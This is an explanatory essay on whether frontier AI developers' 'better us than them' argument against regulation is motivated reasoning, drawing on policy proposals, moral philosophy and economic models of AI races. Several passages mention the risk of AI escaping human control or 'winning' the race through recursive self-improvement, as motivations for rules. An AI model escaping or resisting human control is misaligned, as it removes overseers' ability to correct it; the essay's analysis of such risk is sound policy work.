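# The "better us than them" argument in frontier AI companies' policy positions, and whether it is motivated reasoning

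## The companies, the argument and the rules in dispute

A small number of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The leaders of several of them say publicly that this technology could do catastrophic harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping human control. The companies build it anyway, and when a legislature proposes a rule that would slow them down, they sometimes oppose it. At other times they support such a rule or ask for one. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), written by the company's leaders, acknowledged that the risks made it worth asking why they were building the technology at all.

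A common answer is that somebody will build powerful AI anyway, and that it is safer to have a careful company among the leaders. This is the "better us than them" argument, or "better us" for short. It may be a good reason for what these companies do, but it is also convenient for the people who run them to believe, because it implies that staying ahead improves safety and that a law that slows the company can reduce safety.

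### The developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of general capability yet reached. OpenAI began as a non-profit laboratory in 2015 and set off the current boom when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Sam Altman is its chief executive and Greg Brockman is its president. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, with safety as its declared purpose. Anthropic makes the Claude models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion. Google DeepMind, co-founded by Demis Hassabis, is the AI laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and makes the Gemini models.

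Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, became known in AI for its Llama models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone could download. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, started xAI in 2023; it makes the Grok models and is now also called SpaceXAI. The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, which have published the weights of many of their models. Amodei estimates that American companies' models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on a partisan site.

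Anthropic's leaders have set out the "better us than them" argument at unusual length, so there is more of their reasoning to test. But the tests apply equally to any developer that relies on the argument.

### The argument in its shortest form

Powerful AI is dangerous. Others will build it whether or not we do. The outcome is likely to be safer if a careful company is at the front than if only careless ones are, and we are careful. So we should be at the front.

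In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a company that behaved in the right way could make the total risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist. He bases this partly on the safety of Anthropic's own models and partly on the hope of a "race to the top", in which a successful careful company pushes its rivals to adopt better practices. The "them" in "better us than them" sometimes means a rival company and sometimes a foreign government, as when Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

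The argument leads easily to opposing a rule. Anyone who accepts it should expect a law that holds back the careful company but not the careless ones to make the world more dangerous, and the more dangerous they think AI is, the more strongly they should object. A company can therefore oppose a safety rule without playing down the danger. Amodei concedes that although a leading company has more influence on its rivals, being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

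### What the rules would do

"Regulation" covers measures that affect a developer's speed very differently, and a company's support for one is weak evidence of its attitude to the rest.

Transparency duties hardly slow companies down. They require a company to publish its safety policy, assess the risks of a model and report serious incidents. This takes staff time and may embarrass the company, but it doesn't stop training. The assessment duty is a little more demanding if it applies early. Under Amodei's proposal, as Stanton (2026) describes it in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, a company would have to complete an assessment each time it began training a new frontier model or used one internally, as well as before a commercial release.

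Outside audits vary more. A Massachusetts proposal, on which Anthropic is at odds with Google and OpenAI, would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Another form is the embedded evaluator, an outsider with an office, a badge and a company laptop. Neither need delay a model if the auditor only writes a report. If no model can go on sale until it has passed, the auditor's queue becomes part of every company's schedule. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, made this complaint when he called one such scheme a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait for driving licences. (The remark appears in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026),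 an admiring piece.)

Liability determines who pays after a model has caused harm, so it slows a developer only as far as the developer fears having to pay. That fear depends on whether a victim could prove in court what the model did. It also depends heavily on whether obeying the safety rules protects a company from being sued. Amodei proposes that companies remain liable under ordinary tort law even when they have complied with those rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

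A power to block a model can stop a developer, but how often it would do so depends on the threshold and the procedure. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which the government could block a model only if it threatened at least $1 billion of damage or about 50 deaths or serious injuries, and only by persuading a federal judge. The government would probably seldom use a power with those conditions. An agency that could halt training on its own judgement would constrain developers much more, though both powers would count as "authority to block" in a press release. Neither would do much about a model once other people have copies of its weights.

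Amodei wants to limit the pace of development with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new and significantly more capable model may help to improve its successors. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds the next one with no human involvement. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait. Two or three months is a long time in this industry because American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", as Amodei writes in a passage quoted in The Business Times' *Beyond our control*. However, the wait would not cover commercial sales, so companies could still earn income from a new model during that time.

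OpenAI's leaders prefer limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, with proof of safeguards before each increase in capability. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they have not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen after a breach. Until they do, no one can tell whether the proposal would slow OpenAI, or by how much. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go much further with a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) contrasts their plan with Amodei's.

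Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. It doesn't slow developers by itself, and it can speed them up. Depending on the wording, a company that asks for "one federal standard" may want a strict national rule or a weak one that replaces stricter state rules. Amodei says that a federal bill should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

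### Slowing down alone and slowing down together

The "better us" argument applies quite differently to unilateral restraint and to a common rule. Unilateral restraint means that one developer slows down or accepts a limit while its rivals remain free to continue, whereas a common rule binds every relevant developer at once.

Suppose a careful company is four months ahead of a careless one. If only the careful company stops for six months, it ends up two months behind. If a law stops both for six months, the careful company keeps its four-month lead, and everyone has six more months for safety work. The "better us than them" argument is therefore a reason to resist the first delay but not the second.

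Suppose there is also a foreign developer nine months behind the leader and beyond the reach of the law. A six-month halt at home would cut the lead over it to three months, and a twelve-month halt would put it ahead. So a rule that binds every American company can still amount to unilateral restraint by the United States. The effect depends on how long the delay is compared with the lead over the nearest developer outside the rule. This example unrealistically assumes that nobody changes speed in response, when a follower that copies the leader's results would slow down too. Amodei's answer to the foreign case is to combine domestic rules with export controls on chips, so that the lead is large enough to give up some of it for caution.

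Company leaders draw the same distinction. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* reports that OpenAI wants shared standards so that more cautious developers do not fall behind. The company also says it is making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). That is a fair description of the problem, and it means any common rule needs a way to check that companies are following it.

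The "better us than them" argument justifies a company's refusal to slow down alone, but not its opposition to a rule that would bind all its serious rivals. To oppose such a rule, the company needs a separate reason, such as bad drafting, excessive cost or distrust of the regulator, and that reason may be a good one.

### Motivated reasoning, and three readings

Motivated reasoning is reaching or keeping a belief partly because one wants it to be true, by searching for and weighing evidence in a biased way, usually without noticing. An executive might receive two memos. One concludes that a pause would give the lead to a reckless competitor, and he accepts it after a quick read. The other concludes that the competitor would probably pause as well, and he sends it back with a page of objections. He has told no lies, and each objection may be reasonable, but his reasoning is biased because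 he held the second memo to a higher standard of proof than the first.

A convenient belief is not necessarily the product of motivated reasoning, because such beliefs are sometimes correct. Even a belief that does come from motivated reasoning may be true.

One interpretation is that company leaders sincerely believe the "better us" argument and have good grounds for it. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha rejects the common charge that Amodei is protecting his market position and sees him as someone who feels obliged to describe what he thinks is coming. This is a reader's impression of an essay, so it is weak evidence. Stronger evidence would be that leaders had accepted real losses and backed common rules even when those rules hurt their companies.

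A harsher reading is that the argument is a knowing pretext, which the leaders do not believe, or do not act on, but use because it works. One version of this charge is that companies point to reckless rivals to escape rules. The other is that they point to danger to obtain rules that hurt smaller rivals. The second practice is a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry or firm shapes rules to serve its own interests.

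Sacks makes the second accusation, saying that Anthropic's lobbyists want the rules to apply to models trained with 10²⁵ or more arithmetic operations. Leading models take about 10²⁷, he says, so the rules would also cover start-ups working with models a hundred times smaller. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* repeats the charge and adds that Amodei renewed his call for a slowdown just as Google's Gemini 4 was catching up. But the account of the lobbying comes from a political opponent of the plan, and someone honestly worried about smaller models would also ask for a low threshold. The timing is suggestive at most, and private documents that contradicted the public statements would be much stronger evidence.

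The remaining possibility is that leaders believe the argument, and that their interests have helped to shape the belief. They would then say the same things in private as in public, but would be quicker to see the flaws in a rule that would hurt their company, and slow to ask whether their company is the careful one. Amodei has described part of this pressure himself. According to Quartz, his January 2026 essay called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap", and the essay reads as both a threat assessment and a positioning statement. A leader can recognize this pressure and still be influenced by it. These readings need not apply to whole companies, since colleagues may differ, and one person can be right about the danger of AI but biased about who should build it.

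### The position in December 2026

Leaders of the best-known developers are now publicly asking for limits. On 30 November, within hours of each other, Amodei called on Congress to give the government power to halt dangerous models, and Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on superintelligence. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Hassabis endorsed a proposed global pact on human control of AI, and that no new law had passed in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first such appeal in September. Anthropic has put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. Both companies still released frontier models in the autumn, according to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). Amodei still considers a full stop or pause "infeasible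 and undesirable", and in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* Altman and Brockman call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Democrats, who have promised AI legislation, take control of both houses of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass.

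## The argument's premises and where it can fail

The "better us" argument against a rule has six premises, and only the last two are about the rule itself.

1. Others will build powerful AI whether or not our company does.
2. The risk depends on who leads.
3. Our company is more careful than whoever would lead in its place.
4. We can influence how others build AI only if we are at the frontier ourselves.
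5. This rule would cost us ground to less careful rivals.
6. The danger from losing that ground is greater than the safety the rule would add.

Anyone who accepts the first four premises but doubts either of the last two has a reason to build AI but not to oppose the rule. The last two premises also need new evidence for each bill.

### Reasons for being at the frontier

"Others will build it anyway" can mean that somebody will build powerful AI eventually, or that somebody will build it at about the same time as the company would have. The argument needs something close to the second claim, because if a company's withdrawal delayed everyone by two years, the world would gain two years for safety work. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, suspects that people treat any delay that can't last forever as no delay at all.

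Grace also lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution, such as human cloning, geoengineering and nuclear power. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Progress can be slow even without opposition. Fleming noticed the effect of penicillin mould in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. These cases show that economic value doesn't guarantee fast development, but they are weaker evidence about AI, where several rich companies are already selling the product and competing to improve it. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, a pessimist whom Grace quotes, thought that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, it would delay disaster by perhaps a year, until Facebook's laboratory destroyed the world.

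The argument also assumes that it matters who leads. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi quotes Amodei's view that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", and comments that Amodei has to think this, because Anthropic's strategy makes sense only if competent work and moderate caution can bring the risk down to an acceptable level. If making powerful AI safe were easy, any competent developer would manage it and it would hardly matter who led. If nobody yet knows how to do it, a careful company's AI might be about as dangerous as anyone else's. Grace thinks the builders' good intentions count for very little in that case, and in a later essay, *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023), she argues that the winner of the race may be the AI itself. The premise therefore fits a middle range of difficulty, in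 which care and skill decide the outcome. Whether the problem falls in that range is a technical question, and a company's record with weaker systems is only partial evidence.

The argument depends on how much more careful the company is than whoever would replace it, which may not be its most reckless rival. If a careful company withdrew, its engineers and customers might go to the next most careful developer, and the loss in care would be the difference between the two companies.

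Carefulness can also change during a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and they responded to what their opponent had just done. They were volunteers playing a game, so the result is only suggestive about companies. It gives a careful company some reason to fear falling behind, because it might become less careful, but pulling ahead may also make its rivals more reckless. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise warns that fear of a rival's decisive advantage could drive otherwise responsible actors to cut corners.

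Amodei's evidence about influence comes from recruitment. He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. The blogger thinks this effect is real, though he worries that some candidates name the practice only to fit in. He adds that, as Amodei admits, a company can lead this "race to the top" from second or joint first place. A company that falls from first to second may therefore keep most of its influence, so this premise gives it little reason to resist a rule that delays it by a few months.

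### Reasons for opposing a rule

A rule weakens a company's competitive position only if it slows that company more than its rivals. In September 2026 Amodei called regulation of all American frontier developers the most effective way to slow the pace, because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, which quotes this passage, repeats the charge that such rules would favour incumbents like Anthropic. If that is right, an incumbent could hardly oppose them on the ground that it would lose its lead.

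Whether a rule works also depends on what it restricts. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a formal model of the race, distinguishes a rule that limits how fast every developer works from an accord that requires safety audits but lets each developer choose its own speed.

Whether a loss of ground outweighs a gain in safety depends on the quantities, so it helps to work through an example. All its numbers are invented. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if the careful company leads and 20% if its rival leads, and that each is equally likely to lead. The total risk is

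0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 20% = 15%.

Now suppose that a common rule makes both developers safer and cuts each one's risk by a fifth, to 8% and 16%. It may also change the careful company's chance of leading, which we can call *q*. The new total, in percentage points, is

8*q* + 16(1 − *q*) = 16 − 8*q*.

This is below 15 when 8*q* is greater than 1, which means *q* is above 12.5%. The careful company's chance of leading could fall from 50% to 13% and the rule would still make the world slightly safer.

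If the careful company slows down alone, it cuts only its own risk. The total is then

8*q* + 20(1 − *q*) = 20 − 12*q*,

which is below 15 only if *q* is above 5/12, or about 42%. Suppose its chance of leading falls to 40% in both cases. Slowing alone would raise the total risk to 15.2%, whereas the common rule would lower it to 12.8%.

To use the argument against a common rule, an opponent must also claim that the rule would bind some companies less than others or would be less useful than assumed. If the rival evades half of the rule, its risk falls only to 18%, and the break-even chance rises to 30%. A foreign rival beyond the law's reach in effect evades all of it, so the break-even chance returns to 42%. The rule may also be so badly drafted that it adds no safety, in which case any loss of the lead makes matters worse.

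| What happens | Total risk (%) | Careful company's break-even chance of leading |
|---|---|---|
| Both developers comply | 16 − 8*q* | 12.5% |
| The rival evades half the rule | 18 − 10*q* | 30% |
| Only the careful company slows down | 20 − 12*q* | about 42% |
| The rule slows developers but adds no safety | 20 − 10*q* | 50% |

Karnofsky (2024) gives a respectable version of the complaint about drafting in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, arguing that premature regulation could be ill-conceived and obstruct progress because people still understand the main risks poorly. He now works at Anthropic, according to The American Conservative. Grace replies that ignorant regulators still slow things down, usually without meaning to. That may be enough for someone who only wants AI to arrive later, but it doesn't help if the rule takes a careful company's engineers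 away from safety work while a careless company merely completes the paperwork.

The result also depends on how much safer than its rival the careful company thinks it is. If it estimates its own risk at 2% instead of 10%, and still puts its rival's at 20%, the break-even chance under the common rule rises from 12.5% to about 35%. A company that overrates its own carefulness will therefore overestimate the danger of a rule that binds everyone.

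The example doesn't specify how much a rule would change the chance of leading, and a rule that slows both developers equally may not change it at all. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is delaying its next model by at least six weeks, and will wait longer if its safeguards are still inadequate in January. The decision suggests that Anthropic doesn't consider six weeks decisive. Smaller research projects continue meanwhile, so it will probably lose less than six weeks of progress.

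These calculations assume that none of the careful company's safety work helps its rival. Without that assumption, slowing down alone can look better. Grace built a simple model in which the rival benefits from some of that work. In one setting, unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future, and the rival puts all its effort into speed. If the careful company puts all its effort into safety, its chance of being first falls from 50% to zero, but the rival gets half the benefit of its work. This is still the careful company's best choice, because a rival's victory with some safety is better than its own victory without any. Grace says that her models "probably aren't very good" and that their answers change with the settings, but they still count against the assumption that a careful company must race because its rival does.

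### "If I don't, someone else will" in moral philosophy

Philosophers discussed this kind of reasoning decades before AI companies used it. Bernard Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, describes George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, is in poor health and can't find work. His wife has to work, and the strain on her is harming their small children. An older chemist offers George a decently paid job at a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George refuses because he opposes chemical warfare. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job will go to someone without his scruples who will probably pursue the research "with greater zeal".

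Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effects on overall welfare, implies that George should accept. Williams doubts this, and he objects to how obvious utilitarians find it. Their theory leaves out the idea that each person is "specially responsible for what he does", rather than for what others do. Pomona College's course notes, *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), call the view he attacks "negative responsibility". His alternative rests on integrity, roughly a person's hold on their own deepest commitments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* describes much of his work as an attempt to see how moral theory can avoid alienating people from those commitments.

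George's case resembles that of a careful AI developer, with two differences. George would do good in the job by working less zealously than his replacement, whereas a developer has to work about as fast as its rivals to stay at the frontier. Williams also sets aside the worry that George might set a precedent, because George's choice isn't public enough, but a company that announces its reasons for building dangerous technology can hardly do the same.

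In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975), Jonathan Glover judges acts by their consequences, so he can't simply reply that weapons research is wrong whoever does it. He accepts that an act is not wrong if it truly makes no difference to the outcome. But he notes that a hired killer could use the same excuse, since somebody else will always take the job.

Glover thinks it is no use asking "what if everyone did that?" Once we describe the act fully, the question becomes what would happen if everyone took such a job *when someone equally qualified would otherwise take it*, and the answer is the same as before. He looks instead for effects that the excuse leaves out. A scientist who refuses the job can look for more useful work, and can campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. Taking the job would raise the standing of weapons research among colleagues,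 while refusing it on principle may lower that standing a little. The unsuccessful applicants would not have had this effect, because they would only have complained about the shortage of posts. There are also what Glover calls "spirals", in which one person's choice influences the next person's, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it.

He accepts that other considerations can outweigh such effects. If the scientist is obscure, has a large family and has no hope of other work, it may be better on balance to take the job. He also thinks that refusing just to stay morally pure can be self-indulgent when other people suffer for it. Still, he writes that "acts of moral independence help to create a climate where social pressures are less". This effect would presumably be much larger for a leading AI company than for an unknown chemist.

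Glover also addresses the claim that one's own contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred bandits each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every plate, and the villagers go just as hungry. He concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a share of it, even if nobody could notice that share alone. By this principle, a developer that slightly speeds up the whole field can't count its contribution as zero. Kagan (2011) later examined similar cases, in which many people's acts together do harm but no single act seems to change the outcome.

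In the last part of his essay, Glover considers an objection close to the subject of motivated reasoning. A critic might say that his approach would be disastrous if it became popular, because most people don't think subtly and tend to favour their own interests. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) states the fear more bluntly, saying that people would rationalize all sorts of terrible behaviour. Glover answers that people can learn about spirals and are less foolish than the critic supposes. He adds that a moral view can be correct even if it would be better not to spread it.

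Work on career choice turned the same idea into practical advice. If you take a job, someone else doesn't get it, so your impact is the difference between what happens and what would have happened without you. MacAskill (2014) argues that every moral theory should count making a difference as one important consideration. But the difference is harder to work out than it looks. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference*, points out that the person who would have had your job takes another one, which displaces someone else, and so on.

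80,000 Hours, the careers organization that had popularized the idea of replaceability, warned against relying on it in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). It advised that anyone who used replaceability to argue that they had little impact should explain the claim in detail, and added that people who fit a job well are probably not especially replaceable. By the same reasoning, if a frontier developer is unusually skilled, its withdrawal would probably slow the field, and it can't assume that others would do the same work at the same time.

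According to a post from the Uehiro Centre at Oxford, people can feel wholly responsible for the good they do but less responsible for harm, because they share that responsibility with others. A developer makes this mistake if it takes full credit for making the industry safer but regards the race as everyone's doing.

### Every contender can think itself the careful one

OpenAI wants shared standards to protect cautious developers and presumably counts itself among them, and Anthropic has called safety its purpose from the start. Two rivals can each believe that the world is safer with them in the lead, but they can't both be right. If developers tend to believe this about themselves whether or not it is true, their belief is poor evidence that it is true.

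Suppose, for example, that there are five developers, that the most careful one will certainly believe that it is, and that each of the others has an 80% chance of believing the same about itself. Learning that a developer holds this belief then raises the probability that it is the most careful from 20% to only about 24%.

One of the companies may still be more careful than the others, just as five people who each claim to be the best driver may have different accident records. The objection is therefore a reason to ignore a company's opinion of itself and look at evidence that outsiders can check, such as incidents, independent evaluation results and safeguards that cost the company money. If the company does better on these than its likely replacement, its claim has some support.

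The symmetry also matters for common rules. A developer that doubts its own judgement might treat itself and its rivals as equally risky, at 15% each in the invented example. A rule that cut both risks by a fifth would then lower the total risk to 12%, whoever led. If every developer sincerely thinks its rivals are the reckless ones, each should welcome a rule that binds them all, provided it trusts the inspectors to catch cheating.

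### Belief in inevitability can make itself true

Suppose two developers would each stop if they expected the other to stop. If each is instead convinced that the other will continue, both continue, and they can later cite the result as proof that nobody could have prevented it. Grace uses simple games to show when this can happen.

In her version of an arms race, building costs a player one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten from the other. In what she calls the "suicide race", everyone loses ten if anyone builds. In the game between them, building brings ruin with a probability of 50%, and otherwise the arms race goes on as before. The payoffs to one player follow from those rules:

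| Game | Neither builds | Only you build | Only they build | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | +9 | −10 | −1 |
| Suicide race | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |
| 50% chance of ruin | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |

In the arms race, each player does best by building, whether or not the other builds. In the suicide race, each does best by not building, whatever the other does, so an accurate idea of the danger is enough to stop them without a treaty. With a 50% chance of ruin, each does best by copying the other. In that case "they will build it anyway" is a reason to build, but "they will stop if we stop" is an equally good reason to stop.

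Her example can be extended to any chance of ruin, *d*. A player who builds alone gets 9 − 20*d*, which is negative, and so worse than not building, when *d* is above 45%. Building in response to a builder remains worthwhile until *d* reaches 90%. Between 45% and 90%, the outcome therefore depends on what each player expects the other to do. Grace reports that the median AI researcher in surveys put the chance of human extinction at only 5–10%, which is too low for the objection to apply with her payoffs. But those payoffs treat the loss from ruin as only ten times the loss from building. If ruin is a loss of 100 units instead of 10, the lower limit falls from 45% to about 8%, which is within the researchers' range.

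A defender of the "better us" argument can reply that one company's beliefs don't control its rivals, and that if they really are going to build, the company is correct to expect it. Grace grants much of this, saying that stopping in the hope of a better outcome may make no sense if you know that your opponent is wrongly determined to race. She recommends combining restraint with communication, so that each side learns what the other would do.

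The objection is stronger against leaders who tell governments and the public that the race can't be stopped. This claim can affect what others expect, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials who think falling behind is unacceptable may come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. A leader who believes rivals would continue anyway can test that belief by saying publicly what the company would do if rivals agreed to stop, and what proof it would need.

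## What models of AI races say about one careful developer slowing down

Grace's games give each side two moves, building or not building. Economists and AI policy researchers have studied fuller versions in which developers also choose how fast or how carefully to work. In most of these models, two or more developers compete for a prize that goes to whoever finishes first, and a catastrophe would hurt all of them, whoever caused it. Each developer divides its effort between speed, which improves its chance of winning the prize, and safety, which makes catastrophe less likely. Researchers then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer can gain by changing only its own.

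In such a model, a developer may refuse to slow down alone simply because it would lose the prize. The "better us than them" argument is that slowing down alone would make catastrophe more likely, so a model supports the argument only if slowing down alone also raises the risk of catastrophe in that model.

### Racing to the precipice

Later researchers started from the model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016). Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level (*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, 2021), and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. If there is a disaster, every team gets nothing.

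For example, suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities, each cares only about winning safely itself, and one is ahead by 0.3. The leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.3 and still win, but at any higher level its rival could win by cutting its own safety. At 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70%. If the leader insists on a level of 0.5, the rival will win by choosing a level just below 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to about 80%. But if a rule requires both teams to adopt a level of at least 0.8, the leader can choose complete safety and still win.

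So in this model, the leader has reason both to refuse to slow down alone and to support a common rule. But it can take more precautions than its rival only because it is ahead, not because it is more careful by nature.

Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. They were surprised to find that the danger also grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities and their own. A leader that knows exactly how far ahead it is can cut its safety precautions just enough to win, which leaves very few when the race is close. This result depends partly on the rule that the highest score always wins, however small the margin. In several later models, a small lead only slightly improves a team's chance of winning.

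### Three racing labs and a common rule

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares restraint by one lab with a rule that applies to all labs. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

At full speed, each lab uses 45% of its compute (its chips, data centres and electricity) to serve customers, 50% for capability research and 5% for safety research. Total compute doubles every six months whatever the lab does, so a slower lab has more compute by the time it reaches each later stage. This partly offsets the slowdown, and a lab that halves its research share takes 22.1 months instead of 18.

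The hazard is the rate per month at which catastrophe strikes. It depends on the capability level *F*, the speed of progress and the stock of safety knowledge *S*:

hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed] × e^(−*S*).

Here *h* is the danger of having a model of that capability in use, and *k* is the danger of each step up in capability. A year of safety research at the 5% share multiplies all later hazard by about 0.36. If the hazard adds up to *H* over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). Delay adds months of exposure, but also safety knowledge at each level of capability. With Gan's numbers, the extra knowledge reduces the risk more than the extra exposure increases it. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only add danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs down.

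Three labs compete for commercial leadership. If they all arrive together, each has a one-in-three chance of winning it. If one arrives a year before the other two, which arrive together, its chance is 55%. The losing labs' businesses keep some value, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys all three businesses.

Gan then asks how much a further month of delay must reduce *H* before a lab will accept it. Under a common rule the answer is 0.25%, the monthly discount rate *r*, because no lab loses ground to the others and the only cost is waiting longer for the money. A racing lab requires

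*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of labs, *κ* measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, this is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%. The discount rate counts three times because, in Gan's accounting, each lab bears only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. The rest is the value of a better chance at the prize. A racing lab thus demands 33 times as much safety for a month's delay as the labs would demand together.

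In one model, three racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they follow a shared speed limit set to maximize their joint profits, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 5.8%. It falls further, to 4.1%, if every lab must also raise the share of its compute spent on safety to 25%. Without the speed limit, that safety requirement would lead labs to race harder, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 53.6%.

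The best common rule cuts capability research from 50% of compute to 0.06%. Among common rules that delay arrival by at most 12 months, the lowest chance of catastrophe Gan reports is 47%.

The paper also calculates what happens when one lab restrains itself and its two rivals respond as they like:

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe, one lab restrained | Chance of catastrophe, same share for all labs | Part of the common rule's gain that one lab achieves |
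|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

In this model, one lab's restraint makes catastrophe less likely, though by much less than a common rule would, so the lab has no safety reason to refuse. In the top row, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. The paper's figures imply that about four-fifths of the fall in cumulative hazard comes from the restrained lab's own research, and the rest from its rivals' slowing down. The lab does have a strong commercial reason to refuse, because by the same formulas it would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would drop from one in three to about one in a hundred.

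That result assumes that all the labs are equally dangerous and that each adds its own hazard. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, as in the invented break-even example in the previous section, only the winner can cause a disaster, so a careful team that loses may leave the world worse off. If every lab can cause a disaster during the race, a careful company's restraint removes some danger whoever wins. It removes less if the company is already careful, because there was less danger to remove, and it could backfire if rivals sped up in response. Gan finds that, with *N* labs, a small act of restraint makes rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the business each lab keeps anyway, and speed up if it is worth less. With three labs the threshold is three, which is the ratio Gan assumes.

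The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which offered them as judgements. Gan also assumes the size of the prize and the 50% research share, and sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs settle on that share. From these inputs, the model calculates how slowly labs would go under a common rule and how much safer that would be. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points rather than 69.

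The model can't be fitted if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, or if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, because no strength of contest then produces the assumed 50% share. The 11.8% limit is above the 5–10% that the median AI researcher gives in surveys. At those levels, impatience and the unshared hazard alone would push labs past the 50% share.

Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft. Gan reports checking all of the output. Because Anthropic has a stake in the policy question, an independent replication would be useful.

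### Whether rivals would follow

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about how rivals would respond. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, if one firm can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. This counts against refusing to slow down unilaterally, as long as rivals believe the commitment.

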